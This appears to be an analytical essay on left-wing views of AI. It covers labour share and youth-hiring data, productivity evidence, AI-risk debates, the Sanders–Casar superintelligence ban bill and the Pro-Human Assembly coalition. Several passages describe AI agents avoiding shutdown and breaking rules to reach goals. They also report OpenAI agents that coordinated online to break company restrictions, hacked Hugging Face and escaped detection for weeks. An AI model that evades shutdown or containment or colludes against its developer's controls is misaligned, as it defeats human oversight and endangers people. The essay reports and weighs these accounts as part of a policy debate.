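Another objection, which Trammell discusses in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), is that people will always want some things from other people. Someone with plenty of robot-made goods might prefer a concert by human musicians to more goods, and since the number of musicians can't grow like the number of robots, spending on them could become very large. Trammell doubts that it will. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of America's GDP, and wages in the sector less than 0.6%. Land and fine beaches will also stay scarce and compete for spending, and countries may put any amount of machinery into military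 competition. People also have limited time, so someone who prefers a driverless taxi won't take one with a driver even if it is free.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Trammell and Patel assume, without saying so, that the world continues to support human life at all. They also assume that the law still protects capital owners' property. If workers are no longer needed, a strike costs the owners little, but the owners aren't needed either once AI can manage the machines.

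### Evidence that would separate the accounts

A falling labour share is consistent with several accounts, so it can't be used to establish which is right, although writers often cite it. Marx expected the share to fall, as does anyone who thinks machines are taking over tasks faster than new ones appear. Benanav attributes the fall to workers' weak bargaining position in a slow economy. A fall would also be the first sign of the future that Trammell and Patel describe.

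Growth rates are a more useful test of Benanav's explanation. It will look strong if AI spreads widely while output and productivity both grow slowly. If both grow quickly and employment still falls, his explanation will be wrong about AI, even if it was right about French factories.

Researchers could test Marx's account against the task model by following people who lose work to AI. If translators became teaching assistants, Marx would expect them to hold down teaching assistants' pay, even though no AI does that job. Acemoglu and Restrepo allow for the same pressure, but they would expect it to ease if AI made the economy much more productive or created new, well-paid tasks. Census lists of new occupations, together with pay data, would show whether such tasks were appearing.

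The relation between wages and AI prices should show whether AI has become a near-full substitute for human labour. While radiologists still do something AI can't, cheaper AI can make each of them more productive and raise their pay. Once AI can do the whole job, their pay should fall as AI gets cheaper. Some freelance trades could reach that point decades before the rest of the economy, so a wage collapse in one trade wouldn't prove that AI can replace labour in general.

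The two most dramatic predictions differ on the return on capital. Marx expected it to fall as machines replaced workers, while Trammell and Patel expect it to stay high however many machines people build. Nvidia's profits can't show which is right because they may be economic rent from a temporary chip shortage. The return on ordinary data centres after supply has caught up would be better evidence.

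In Forethought's interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating, meaning that machines can build more machines without human help. One simple indicator is how much labour it takes to build the equipment AI runs on. Data centres still need large construction crews.

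## What has happened to jobs and pay so far

The left's most quoted forecast about AI and work comes from *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, published in October 2025 by Senator Bernie Sanders's Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff. It warned that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs, or roughly three in five, within ten years. Just over a year later, US unemployment was 4.0%, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). One year can't refute a ten-year forecast, but the way the staff produced the number is a good reason not to rely on it.

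### How ChatGPT produced the 97 million

The staff used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rate 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations, taken from a US government database. Each rating estimated whether technology could do all of the task within ten years, part of it, all of it with a human involved, or none of it. The staff combined these ratings into a score for each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplementary ones, and treated the score as the percentage of workers who would lose their jobs.

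Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people and has two core tasks and one supplementary task. If the core tasks score 100% and 50% and the supplementary task scores zero, the weighted average is 60%, so the method counts 60,000 lost jobs. Adding up all occupations gave 97 million lost jobs. The total included 89% of fast-food and counter workers, 83% of customer service representatives and 40% of registered nurses.

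Economists call the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up its "exposure". Exposure is a guess about what is technically possible, and employers may find the technology too expensive or too unreliable to buy. If they do buy it, they may still need many of their workers, because lower prices can attract more customers. If AI does 40% of the work of a firm's 100 bookkeepers, 60 can do the rest. But if lower prices increase demand for the firm's bookkeeping by half, it needs 90.

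One of the report's own examples shows how different the two numbers can be. A JPMorgan Chase executive told investors that the bank expected its operations staff to shrink by about 10% over five years while its business grew by more than 25%. Each remaining employee would then handle roughly 40% more business, even though the number of jobs fell by only about 10%.

The report is also careless with some of its evidence. Its summary quotes UnitedHealth as expecting that "AI will direct over half of our calls", but the full sentence, in a later table, ends with "to the best resource". The company was talking about routing calls, a much smaller job than answering them.

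The staff admitted that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and called their result one potential future. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, was less careful. It said AI could replace "up to" 97 million jobs, which makes the figure sound like a maximum. The figure is only the sum of a chatbot's guesses, and the true number could be higher or lower.

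### Young Americans in exposed jobs

Exposure ratings are more useful for deciding which jobs to watch. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used them to sort occupations into five groups and counted the people on employers' payrolls. The data come from ADP, a payroll company, and cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026.

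After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% across the sample.

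The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It was widest in occupations where people used Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them. Where people mainly used Claude to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising. Base salaries followed similar trends in exposed and other jobs, although these figures leave out bonuses and shares. Other researchers have found similar falls in hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

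AI is not the only possible cause. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and exposed jobs can more often be done from home. The economists therefore repeated their comparison, adjusting for these differences.

| What the comparison allows for | Change in employment at ages 22–25, most exposed fifth of occupations compared with least exposed |
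|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points, not clearly different from zero |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but education could explain half of it. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so recent graduates may be less well prepared than earlier ones. However, AI is particularly good at the formal, written knowledge that universities teach. Controlling for education may therefore remove part of AI's own effect, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues give a range of 9 to 18 points.

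The pandemic also makes the starting point harder to choose. By mid-2020 the most exposed occupations had gained about 13 points on the least exposed, and by late 2022 they had lost that gain. They then lost another 17 points, so a return to normal would not explain the whole decline.

A more serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 2 points in the government's American Community Survey and 13 in ADP's records. ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm, and some young people may have found work at small firms outside the sample. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. Something has clearly gone wrong for young people looking for office jobs, but 19% is probably too high for the country as a whole.

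### France, Canada and Denmark

French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, a post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for France's central bank, compared permanent hires in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen since November 2022 by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The gap was much smaller among older workers. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall in the most exposed occupations at about 75,000 young hires a year.

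Young workers in the most exposed occupations were also leaving permanent jobs 23% less often, so that number does not mean 75,000 jobs were lost. Suppose a firm used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 90. With both changes, it would hire 72 and lose about 69, so its young workforce would still grow, by about 3 a year instead of 10. But graduates looking for work there would find 28 fewer openings. Bergeaud and colleagues found that total employment at firms reporting heavy use of AI did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

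In France, it is hard to separate the effects of AI on jobs from those of remote work. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out that jobs that are easier to do from home are also easier to automate. The French researchers had a language model rate the occupations, partly on whether they require physical presence, so the ratings partly measure how easily a job can be done remotely. France's rising youth unemployment is also weak evidence about AI. It reached 21.5% in late 2025, but OFCE (2026), a French research institute, attributes the rise mainly to more young people entering the labour market. The share of young people in work rose slightly.

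French firms' own reports suggest that AI's effects are still small. Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67% of firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI in early 2026, but only 31% of those had seen productivity gains, or about one firm in five overall. The same firms expect larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. By contrast, in a euro-area survey described by Banque de France (2026), manufacturing and service firms that used AI more tended to expect faster job growth. This may be because firms that are already growing have more money to spend on AI.

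Looking only at jobs exposed to AI can mislead. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Canadian employers had also cut youth hiring in jobs with little exposure to AI. A general slowdown can't by itself explain why exposed jobs did worse in France and the United States, but it probably explains part of the difficulty young people in all three countries describe.

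The best-known evidence of no effect comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in late 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Using chatbots had no significant effect on either, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour a week.

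This study separates the effects of AI from those of other changes better than the American one does, because it compares people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't. But a chatbot in 2024 could do much less than an agent in late 2026. Danish collective agreements may also slow changes in pay. And since the survey covered people who already had jobs, it is a poor guide to the effects on people firms never hired.

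### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 American layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, or about 0.3% of the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

The count could be wrong in either direction. A company that hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that it is adopting AI. Commonwealth Bank blamed a voice bot for 45 job cuts that it later reversed. Other companies may keep quiet about AI to avoid angering staff. The count also misses most of what the American and French payroll data show, because employers can stop recruiting graduates without laying anyone off.

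Goldman estimates that data-centre construction has added 319,000 jobs above trend, but comparing that number with the 208,000 layoffs doesn't show that AI has created more work than it has removed. The layoffs happened over three and a half years, and many of those people will have found other jobs. The construction jobs exist now and will last only while companies keep building. They also go to different people, since a laid-off graphic designer can't easily become an electrician. Goldman thinks AI is already holding back employment in graphic design, marketing, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

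### A labour share below half

Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The year is on course to be the first with a share below half since records began in 1929, International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). The share was about 58% in 1970, and most of the fall came before ChatGPT, so we can infer little about AI from the figure, though left-wing critics have every reason to quote it.

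Economists have several explanations for the earlier fall. Sanders's staff emphasise the decline of unions, which represented more than a third of American workers in 1945 and now represent about a tenth. David Autor and colleagues argued in 2020 that sales had moved towards very profitable "superstar" firms, which pay out a smaller share of their revenue in wages. Import competition weakened factory workers' bargaining position. Critics of platform power can cite the superstar explanation, although a firm can become a superstar by being better as well as by keeping rivals out.

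The latest fall may also be partly due to rapid economic growth, because profits often rise faster than pay when growth picks up. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026).

AI can also lower the labour share without making anyone richer. Gross domestic income includes the money needed to replace worn-out equipment, and AI chips lose their value quickly. Suppose workers receive $50 of an economy's $100 income. If the economy produces another $1 that only covers the wear on data centres, the labour share falls to 49.5%, although workers earn the same and owners have gained nothing. Labour's share of income after depreciation would better measure who is benefiting.

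A falling share also doesn't mean that pay is falling. Sanders's staff say that real wages for the average worker have dropped by nearly $30 a week since 1973, while productivity has risen by 150%. Their wage series leaves out managers, as well as benefits such as health insurance. Weekly pay also falls when people work shorter hours, as Americans now do. Pay has lagged far behind productivity, but the staff chose a measure that makes the gap look particularly wide.

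### More code, but not as much more software

Programming should show AI's effect on productivity earlier than most work, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record what they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer submitted doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is impressive, but developers under such an order have a reason to split one large change into two small ones, which would raise the count without adding output.

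Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

The first two numbers are consistent if writing code is only part of the work. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, with 36 spent writing code and 64 spent deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, it takes 13 hours. The release then takes 77 hours, so the same team can produce 30% more releases in the same time. Speeding up the writing further could save at most another 13 hours per release, unless AI also took over some of the other 64.

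The download figures give more reason to doubt a boom. People have limited time for new apps, so some of the extra software may have few users. But the figures leave out programs that companies write for their own use, which may be where AI helps most.

AI's effect on the whole economy also appears smaller than the programmers' activity would suggest. American output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). That is close to the average since 1947. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit remained at 37%.

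### Which critics have been right so far

Alex Hanna's claim that AI is "not going to take your job" has held up well for most people who already had a job, but badly for a 23-year-old looking for a first one in customer service or software. Critics who doubt AI's reach can point out that productivity growth has been ordinary, but they now need another explanation for the hiring gap, and interest rates don't explain it.

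Sanders's staff were right to worry about employers' intentions, but they should not have estimated how many jobs would be lost. Nothing in the payroll data resembles the start of 97 million job losses. Benanav expects insecure work without mass unemployment, which fits the record better, although he thinks stagnation causes the insecurity, and that is hard to reconcile with growth of 4.3%.

Brynjolfsson's call-centre study found that AI helped novices most, but his payroll study finds employers hiring fewer of them. These findings can both be true, because if AI lets each novice handle 30% more calls, an employer with the same number of calls needs 77 novices instead of 100. Labour process theorists can claim some support from this, since the employer decides what to do with the time workers save.

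Freelancers may have done worse than employees, and payroll records don't cover them. Xiang Hui and colleagues found that writers and editors on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, got 2% fewer jobs per month and earned about 5% less after ChatGPT's release. That study covers only the first months of 2023. Since then, the translators and illustrators whom Merchant and Doctorow write about have had to compete with much better models, and nobody has published evidence of similar quality on their incomes.

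The data also predate the models released in autumn 2026. The Danish surveys ended in 2024, the French figures in March 2026 and the American payroll data in June 2026. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time had passed and firms still made only modest use of it.

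Some effects will take much longer to appear. Today's experienced accountants and programmers learned their trades in the kind of junior jobs that employers are now leaving unfilled. If AI can't replace experienced workers too, firms may run short of them in the 2030s, and the few juniors hired in 2025 could then be in a very strong position to negotiate higher pay.

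## Left critics who expect AI to be powerful

Some left critics worry mainly about much more capable AI models, whose effects can't be judged from payroll records up to 2026. They take the companies' predictions seriously but disagree about the consequences. Populist politicians such as Bernie Sanders expect owners to keep the gains while workers lose bargaining power. Writers such as Garrison Lovely add that companies racing for profit could lose control of what they build. Others, including the software engineer Sean Goedecke, think the left overlooks people AI can help.

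### How a threat lowers pay

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, calls his side "AI populists". In Common Dreams' *'We Don't Have to Let It Happen'* (2026), he urged Americans to resist the future that "AI oligarchs" want for them.

Populists often quote the owners. The data-centre moratorium bill that Sanders brought before the U.S. Congress lists billionaires' fortunes next to their forecasts. It quotes Bill Gates, worth $101 billion, predicting that humans "won't be needed for most things". The bill also cites Amazon's reported plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. The 2025 New York Times article that revealed those plans described a milder goal, in which Amazon hoped to sell twice as much by 2033 without hiring 600,000 people it would otherwise have needed.

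AI can lower a worker's wage even if her employer never uses it. Suppose she brings in $50 an hour for a firm and could earn $20 elsewhere. If the firm has no other way to get the work done, the two might split the $30 difference and settle on a wage of $35. Now suppose the firm could buy an AI system that does the same work for $40 an hour. It could then make $10 an hour without her, so only $20 is left to split, and her wage falls to $30. If the price of the AI drops to $24, her wage falls to $22. She keeps her job throughout, so employment figures would not show the change. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar trends in base salaries in jobs exposed to AI and in other jobs, so this had not happened on a large scale by mid-2026.

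LPE Project, a blog on law and political economy, argues that companies use the threat of AI to impose harder work and lower pay, and that policymakers should therefore reject the story behind it. The threat works just as well if it is a bluff, as long as workers believe it. In April 2026 New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, warned that "AI and robots are coming for human jobs" at the launch of Union Now, a campaign to support strikes and organising drives, according to Naked Capitalism (2026). By LPE Project's reasoning, his warning helped employers, and a frightened worker on her own may indeed accept less. But she may end up with more if fear leads her to join a union.

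### Racing for profit and losing control

Lovely, a journalist, interviewed or corresponded with about three dozen people for the cover story of Jacobin's winter 2024 issue. He argued that AI able to do any job would be capitalists' dream worker, because it would need no wages and couldn't join a union. Companies therefore have an enormous incentive to build it, although some of their leaders say it could wipe out humanity. In *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, Robinson's interview with him for the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, Lovely explained why he doesn't trust the companies to regulate themselves.

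People could lose control of an AI even if it doesn't hate them. Developers reward a model for getting results. When a model works towards a goal over many steps, breaking a rule or avoiding a shutdown may help it reach the goal, even though nobody told it to do either. A more capable model can find more ways to do this, and they are harder to notice.

Competition makes companies accept more of this risk than the public would. Suppose a company worth $500 billion can earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model six months early. Doing so adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. The expected damage is $100 billion. But the shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $500 million and the early release pays. Executives presumably want to survive too, which should restrain them,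 but less so if they think a rival will release something equally dangerous anyway.

Motives other than profit could also produce such a race. Sanders fears a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A socialist state owned the Chernobyl reactor. Public ownership would remove the shareholders from the example above, but a government competing with China could make much the same calculation.

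The most striking recent evidence comes from OpenAI, where more than 1,000 AI agents got onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The agents also hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One message read, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Anyone who thinks models merely parrot text can reasonably doubt that the agents meant this, but they hacked Hugging Face either way. The incident shows that a leading developer failed to contain its own agents, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody could stop a more capable system.

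### Phillips against Seymour and Robinson

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The British socialist writer Richard Seymour responded that AI risk was "100 percent bullshit", a publicity game the industry had played for more than a decade. Nathan Robinson, who edits Current Affairs and had interviewed Lovely, said he was still confused about how AI would kill everyone. "What's the mechanism?" he asked. "A robot sets up a secret lab where it makes a deadly virus?"

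Leigh Phillips, a socialist science writer, answered them in Jacobin with *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). He accepts that Silicon Valley made expensive promises about cryptocurrency and virtual worlds that came to nothing. He also lists earlier predictions of doom, including the Y2K computer bug and the fear that a particle collider would create a black hole. But he points out that the wolf does come at the end of the story of the boy who cried wolf, so past false alarms are a reason to examine the evidence carefully rather than skip it.

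His Y2K example supports his argument more than he suggests. The bug did little damage partly because governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing their software beforehand, and a prevented disaster looks much like a false alarm afterwards.

Robinson's question has a partial answer. In 2025, Samuel King and colleagues used AI to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of about 300 designs worked. People did the laboratory work, so nobody needed a robot or a secret lab. An AI system with internet access could also pay or deceive people into helping it. But those viruses can't infect humans, and one that spread between people would be much harder to design. Killing everyone on earth would be harder still. Robinson's case against extinction risk is therefore stronger than Seymour's case against AI risk in general. Phillips says someone can find extinction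 implausible and still think that advanced AI poses far greater dangers than the sceptics admit.

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman is more impatient. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, he complains that "deniers" call AI a silly parrot and, when that argument stops working, call it a bubble. He replies that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft will spend three times the cost of the Marshall Plan on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone. This shows how strongly the companies believe in AI, but not that they are right. A crash wouldn't prove them wrong either, since online shopping survived the dot-com crash.

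### Who gains from a warning

Some of the people giving such warnings have acted against their own interests, which is a reason to doubt the critics who call the warnings criti-hype and think they mainly help the industry. Coxon gave up his job, and said that his colleagues' fears were "not a marketing stunt". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, names two people still in the industry, an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, who endorsed the proposed ban even though it could send them to prison for building superintelligence.

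Phillips also cites sources outside the industry, such as Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, and the British government's AI Security Institute. But Bailey warned about banks' computer systems, a much narrower danger than extinction. Estimates of the risk of extinction often come from people like Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts it above 10% within a decade. Hubinger knows the technology far better than Bailey does, but there is no record of past cases from which to calculate such a number. The independent evidence is therefore strongest for serious but limited harms.

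Companies can still profit from looking dangerous. On 3 September OpenAI released Astra, a model its president said might count as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person. Sanders announced his bill the same day, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The same power that alarmed him would attract investors. In the week he unveiled the bill, chief executives also urged the United Nations to act, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Regulation may even protect a large company's market position, because it can afford safety tests that might bankrupt a start-up.

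A company that promises to stop developing AI gives up nothing until it has to keep the promise. Meta and OpenAI have said they would halt development if their models became too dangerous to operate, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says none of them has taken meaningful steps to honour these promises. Casar told reporters that some people in the industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Companies would behave this way if they enjoyed being feared but didn't want to be stopped, or if they sincerely feared a less careful rival.

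The linguist Hagen Blix would rather drop the argument over hype. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, he says that hardly any problem would disappear if the hype did, because the trouble lies in the political projects that AI serves. This is convincing when an employer uses a mediocre chatbot to cut pay, but less so for catastrophes, because how much people should give up to prevent one depends on whether the danger is exaggerated.

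### What AI can do for people who are poor, disabled or ill

Goedecke argues in *The left-wing case for AI* that critics overlook benefits to people who are poor, disabled or ill. There is good evidence for some of these. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues described a man with motor neurone disease who could no longer speak clearly. Electrodes in his brain recorded his attempts to speak. Software then predicted the sounds, and a language model helped turn them into words by predicting which words were likely, the ability that critics deride as autocomplete. The system was about 97% accurate and let him talk to his family again.

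Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health, a low-cost provider. Clinicians who used an AI assistant that warned them about possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. OpenAI helped to run the study, and patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries, so the benefit to their health remains uncertain. Sama's staff in Nairobi also labelled descriptions of sexual abuse for OpenAI, so the same company can help some of a city's residents while exploiting others.

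Whether cheap AI helps poor people depends on what help they had before. Suppose a tenant facing eviction has a 70% chance of keeping her home with a lawyer, 50% with a chatbot and 30% with no help. If she can't get a lawyer, the chatbot raises her chances by 20 points. But if the city closes its legal aid office because everyone has a chatbot, the chances of tenants who used to get a free lawyer fall by 20 points. Goedecke's argument is strongest where AI adds to the help people already have, and populists have good reason to watch for cuts justified by AI.

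### Remedies that pull in different directions

Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) argues that dealing with either job disruption or security dangers means taking on the industry's concentrated power. Populists and people worried about catastrophe often want different policies, although this argument makes it sound as if they agree.

| Policy | Owners' power | Risk of losing control | People who rely on AI |
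|---|---|---|---|
| Split up the leading developers | Probably falls | May rise, because more companies join the race | May pay less |
| Publish models' weights | Falls | May rise, because nobody can recall a dangerous model | Can use a model without its developer's permission |
| Pause new models | May rise for those who own existing models | Falls while the pause holds | Keep present tools but wait longer for better ones |

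Antimonopoly liberals have spent years asking for more competition. If Lovely is right about the race, more competition between the most advanced developers is dangerous unless the government also limits what they may build.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar tried to set such a limit in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on less powerful but still "advanced" AI. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce both.

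The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's bill changed within three weeks. In early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposed to cover systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that under the later text, a system has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The earlier wording might have covered models already on sale. Even under the later wording, whether a system is covered depends largely on which humans a court chooses for the comparison. The best models of late 2026 do mathematics far better than most people, but even the most successful one failed more than half of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects when judged against professionals.

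The bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can test for that ability by letting a system try, so Casar emphasised what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions, Roll Call reported. The part about deception needs careful drafting, because any chatbot that can bluff at poker can deceive a human, and a strict reading could ban a good deal of ordinary software.

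The pause would apply to models whose training takes at least 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips can do 10²⁵ operations in about a month, which would cost roughly $14 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour. OpenAI probably passed this threshold with GPT-4, released in 2023. The pause would therefore affect many more companies than the few at the frontier. As training methods improve, someone could also eventually build a dangerous model below the threshold.

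The pause would begin at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, which gives a president a lot of influence. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one who liked AI could end it sooner by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, so approval before release would have come too late to stop them. The department's power to monitor systems at every stage would matter more. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

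People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a sentence that Sen. Bernie Sanders's office compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means losing the legal right to exist or do business.

Cappelletti reported that the bill was very unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A rival proposal from a Democrat and a Republican, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would only have a government agency publish voluntary guidelines, according to Common Dreams. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence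 seriously, wanted "a more measured approach".

Sanders also had elections in mind, saying in Wu's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026) that "candidates have got to start talking about it now." Senator Elizabeth Warren had endorsed a pause on advanced AI the week before, as Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes*.

The main practical objection to a pause is that China might carry on while America stopped. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. But Reagan kept his missiles until the treaty required both sides to destroy theirs, whereas Sanders would pause before negotiating. Compliance would also be harder to check. Inspectors could count missiles, but they can't easily tell from outside whether a data centre is training a banned model or answering customers' questions. A treaty is still worth pursuing, since neither government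 gains from a system that nobody controls, but it would need a way to check how the chips are being used.

Goedecke's readers might worry that a pause would harm people who are ill. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about "medical breakthroughs". The Nairobi clinics did well with a model from 2024, so a pause on new models need not take such tools away. It could delay treatments that only a better model would find, and nobody knows how many such treatments there are.

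### Sharing a platform with Steve Bannon

Eight days before unveiling the bill, Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, also spoke. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) described the event as an attempt to make Congress act faster. The Future of Life Institute organised it, and had also held the New Orleans conference where Bracy found herself agreeing with right-wing influencers. The participants included Liz Shuler, who leads the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, and Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reported that Coxon was also due to take part.

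One argument for such a coalition is that most laws need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate to get past a filibuster, and neither party has held that many seats since early 2010. If the danger is as great as Lovely and Phillips think, companies could build dangerous AI before the left wins a majority. Conservative and progressive voters have already formed this coalition in some places, where both helped to defeat data centres.

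*The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), published by the Trotskyist World Socialist Web Site, calls the assembly an alliance with "the fascist right". It argues that Sanders and the union leaders gave respectability to people workers should be fighting. One speaker, Amy Kremer, had led the group that organised the Washington rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Another, Senator Marsha Blackburn, has promised to deport immigrants "whether it takes planes, trains or starships". In the site's view, the assembly diverts anger at Trump and the political establishment into a movement that includes his supporters.

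The site also objects to the organiser's money. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin gave it about $665 million in 2021. In 2022 the institute offered $100,000 to a foundation linked to a Swedish outlet that spreads antisemitic conspiracy theories. The institute says it withdrew the offer and never paid. Musk's 2015 donation is poor evidence that he benefits from the campaign now, because the pause would apply to his own AI company. The site rejects Democrats and union leaders on principle, so it would probably have condemned Sanders and Shuler for appearing together.

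Its objection is harder to dismiss when applied to what followed the speeches. The assembly launched a coalition of more than 50 organisations to lobby state legislatures from January, and a "freeze AI" campaign that called a national walkout for 20 October. Kremer's new group, Humans First, was running a 35-stop bus tour against data centres. Shared campaigns can give her supporters, contacts and publicity she can later use for other purposes, and a union with many immigrant members may lose their trust by joining. The coalition will also agree most easily on slowing AI down. Blackburn is unlikely to support Sanders's plan for a public wealth fund, so the populists could win a freeze and still get nothing for workers.

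Left and right can vote together without organising together. In 2013, after Snowden's disclosures, the Democrat John Conyers and the Republican Justin Amash proposed to end the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records. The House rejected the proposal by only 12 votes, with 111 Democrats and 94 Republicans in favour.

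## Taxing AI companies and owning them publicly

A freeze on AI would leave its present owners in place. Sanders also wants the public to own a half stake in each of the largest AI companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman met him in June 2026 and liked the principle, but they remained far apart on the size of the stake (Associated Press, 2026). President Trump said a public stake "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". About seven in ten Americans surveyed that month thought the government should require the companies to hand over half of their stock (Schena, 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*).

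### Taxes, basic income and shares

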